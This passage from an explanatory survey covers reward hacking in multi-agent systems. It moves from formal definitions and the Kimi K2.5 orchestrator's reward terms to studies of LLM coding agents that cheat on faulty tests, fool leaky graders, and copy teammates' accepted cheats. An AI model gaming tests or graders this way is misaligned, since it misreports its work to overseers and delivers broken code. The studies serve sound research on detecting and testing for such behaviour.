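The environment put ACC-MARL at a disadvantage because the method is designed for full information about the agents' states but received only partial observations here. In ACC-MARL's own test environments, SpecMAGIC did as well or better, with a larger advantage on unfamiliar missions and in teams of four.

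SpecMAGIC's agents use an adapted form of GenZ-LTL, the method that fell to 80% when Guo and colleagues moved it from one agent to two. This suggests that training alongside other agents helps, but the results aren't directly comparable because the missions differed and SpecMAGIC's agents had twice as many steps to complete them.

The planner also scales to larger teams. An automaton for the whole mission had about 99 states with three agents and 1,789 with five. With ten agents, it had more than 118,000 states when the program reached its one-hour limit. For these three team sizes, the planner explored only about 8, 10 and 13 partial plans on average, respectively. Success fell slightly as the team grew, and fell more when agents trained in a small team were moved to a larger one, where they met more traffic.

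For missions without an end, the agents broke a rule in 5% of runs when they had only individual missions, and in 16% when they also had to meet order and count requirements.

The planner needs a report at every step of which propositions are true for each agent, so the team must communicate constantly. In the tests in ACC-MARL's environments, each agent ran its own copy of the planner, but every copy still needed the reports from all the agents.

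## Does a reward that is safe for one agent stay safe in a group?

Agents maximise a score whether the designer writes the mission as numbers, an automaton or a formula, and that score may leave out part of what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means raising the written reward while doing worse at the mission. The chefs who delivered hundreds of one-onion soups did this, and so did the Avalon teams that cheated their graders.

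### When is a written reward safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, for a single agent. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be a policy's value under the written reward and $J_m(\pi)$ its value under a reward that captures the mission exactly. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

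$$J_w(\pi') > J_w(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_m(\pi') < J_m(\pi)$$

If there is no such pair, a learner that raises the written reward can never make the mission go worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1, but the designer rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, this reward is unhackable, because omitting the kitchen's value of 1 is never enough to reverse the ranking of two policies. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

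The reward for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its written reward rises from 0 to ½, but its value under the mission falls from 1 to ½. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stationary policies, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the mission does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove this limit.

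By contrast, a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable reward that isn't constant and doesn't copy the mission's ranking, except in the degenerate case where all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception as a correction.

The definition is strict, because one reversed pair makes a reward hackable even if no learner would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test. It counts a policy trained on the written reward as hacking only if the policy serves the mission worse than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

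### From policies to joint policies

This theorem seems to have no published extension to joint policies. A team with a central controller doesn't need one, since it is a single MDP. Agents that choose their actions separately can't produce every distribution over joint actions, but if they share a reward, the same result follows from a short argument.

Suppose the written reward is unhackable but gives equal value to two joint policies that are worth 2 and 5 to the mission. Gradually changing the first policy into the second takes the mission's value through every number in between. If a joint policy worth between 2 and 5 had a higher written value than these two, the written reward would rank it above the policy worth 5. If it had a lower written value, the written reward would rank it below the policy worth 2. Either would be a hack, so its written value must equal theirs.

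These in-between policies fill a region of the space of action probabilities. A value is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities, so if it is constant on a region, it is constant everywhere. The written reward therefore gives every policy the same value. Swapping the two rewards in the argument rules out the opposite case, in which the mission has a tie and the written reward doesn't.

When each agent has its own reward, a natural definition of hacking is switching to a policy that raises the agent's own value and lowers the group's. Aligned individual rewards rule this out by definition, but a reward that is safe for a lone agent may still allow it in a group. In the example of the server that slows down under load, a lone agent's reward is the mission itself, so the agent can't hack it. But when two agents each send 3 units, either can raise its own reward by sending more, which lowers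 the total.

Alignment also covers only one agent changing its action at a time. In the climbing game, suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays C, for a shared reward of 0. Agent 1 could raise it to 6 by switching to B, and agent 2 could raise it to 11 by switching to A. If both switch at once, it falls to −30.

### Rewarding a model for using a team

Designers who move from one agent to many often add reward terms about teamwork, and agents can hack each of these too. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a language model that the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot trained as an orchestrator. The model can answer a request alone or create sub-agents, give them tasks and combine their results.

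The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations. The team chose this design because you can't judge how well each sub-agent did from whether the final answer is correct. Freezing the sub-agents also leaves the orchestrator with an ordinary single-agent problem.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

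$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result. An orchestrator trained on that term alone can end up doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. This is probably because an untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so it earns more by working alone and stops trying to delegate. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents. But this can lead to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully. To discourage this, the Kimi Team added $r_{\text{finish}}$, the share of sub-tasks completed.

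Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose a correct result earns 1, each sub-agent earns 0.05, and completing every sub-task earns 0.5. The average rewards might be:

| Orchestrator's behaviour | Result only | With reward for sub-agents | With completion term too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Divides the work among four sub-agents | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
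| Works alone, creates ten sub-agents that never finish | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Works alone, creates ten sub-agents with trivial tasks | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

The completion term makes real teamwork better than creating sub-agents that never finish, but trivial tasks are easy to complete and now earn the most. The Kimi Team remove this hack by reducing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which leaves only the first column. These bonuses don't come from a shaping potential, so they can change which behaviour is best while their weights are positive.

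The Kimi Team also limit how long a run may take, measured in critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}$ steps (usually one) and may start a group of sub-agents, where sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}$ steps. Only the slowest one counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

Suppose a search takes 60 steps. Splitting it evenly among four sub-agents takes $1 + 15 = 16$ critical steps, while splitting it 45, 5, 5 and 5 takes 46. Adding ten pointless sub-agents with two steps each to the even split leaves the count at 16, so the orchestrator neither gains from them nor is penalized for the wasted computation.

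The trained swarm scored 79.0% on a benchmark of wide searches, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5. Zhang found no other public industrial system whose developers disclose training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and notes that the published details aren't enough to reproduce this one. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how much each reward term contributes.

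### Cheating that spreads without training

Agents can also start hacking a reward because of what they see their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In the team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

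When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record didn't receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

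In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so part of the gap may come from problems that tempted everyone. A later experiment avoided this by planting the records:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
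| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In an informal check described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the hack, but it never removed it either.

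Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. The acceptance may act as permission, or the cheat may show agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The experiments support both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents still copied. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 also cheated.

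Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when it contained an accepted one.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid set the behaviour of only the planted agents, so this gap too may partly reflect how tempting it was to cheat on each problem.

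The habit of cheating only sometimes carried over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

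These experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 used only GPT-5.6 Luna. In most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which cheating started without being planted, when one agent found a loophole in a proof checker. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones.

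### When does a hack keep spreading?

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models on a grader that a program could fool, for example by adding a file that reports failed tests as passed. The models learned such hacks, and the researchers then showed the resulting code to agents that had not had this training and were working on other tasks. After seeing ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 used the hack in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and under 1% for GPT-5.5.

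They also passed code along chains of agents, each of which saw $k$ accepted programs from the one before. When hacks are rare, we can estimate their growth from three numbers. Let $x$ be the share of accepted programs that are hacks, $\theta$ the probability that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one, and $u$ the probability that it passes when it has seen none. An agent sees a hack with probability of about $kx$, so the next share is roughly

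$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\; x$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the share is multiplied by 0.56 at each link if agents usually solve the task ($u = 0.9$), and by 1.25 if they usually fail ($u = 0.4$). This fits what Hu and colleagues observed. Honest solutions diluted the hacks over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains after the original source had left. A test using only easy tasks could therefore miss the problem.

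### Testing the group as well as the agent

Vaid's agents had the same weights alone and in a team, so a low rate of cheating in solo tests is poor evidence of how a team will behave. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests. A useful version of this test would plant an accepted cheat in some runs and a rejected one in others, because agents copied both. The solo test should also include every instruction the team will receive, because a single sentence about acceptance raised cheating even without teammates.

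Group size matters because a larger group is more likely to contain a first cheat. Suppose each of $n$ agents cheats with probability 7% in the first round, and the system accepts every cheat. In the second round, an agent cheats with probability 96% if any teammate has cheated and 7% otherwise. Its overall probability of cheating is then

$$0.96 - 0.89 \times 0.93^{\,n-1}$$

| Agents | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
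|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in the second round | 7% | 24% | 66% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that first cheats are independent and that every agent sees all the others' work. In Vaid's experiments, team size alone had little effect. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Designers should therefore vary both the number of agents and how much of each other's work they can see.

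A designer can look for ways one agent can gain while the group loses by freezing all the agents but one, training that one on its own reward, and measuring the group's performance on the mission before and after. At the server, this test would reveal the problem as soon as a second agent arrived. The agents must not be trained on the measure used. Hu and colleagues used a strict grader that called each program directly. They counted a program as a hack when it contained a known trick, passed the leaky grader and failed the strict one.

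The same check should cover the orchestrator that assigns the work. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators could favour agents that hacked, even when the orchestrators didn't adopt the hack themselves. Those agents received more tasks, while the group delivered worse code. Similarly, rewarding only the selected agent can favour a confident style over a correct answer. Code review reduced the number of hacks delivered, though separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

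Changing one agent at a time would still miss failures like the one in the climbing game, where two changes are harmful only together. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so with more than a small team, a designer can test only a sample of these combinations.
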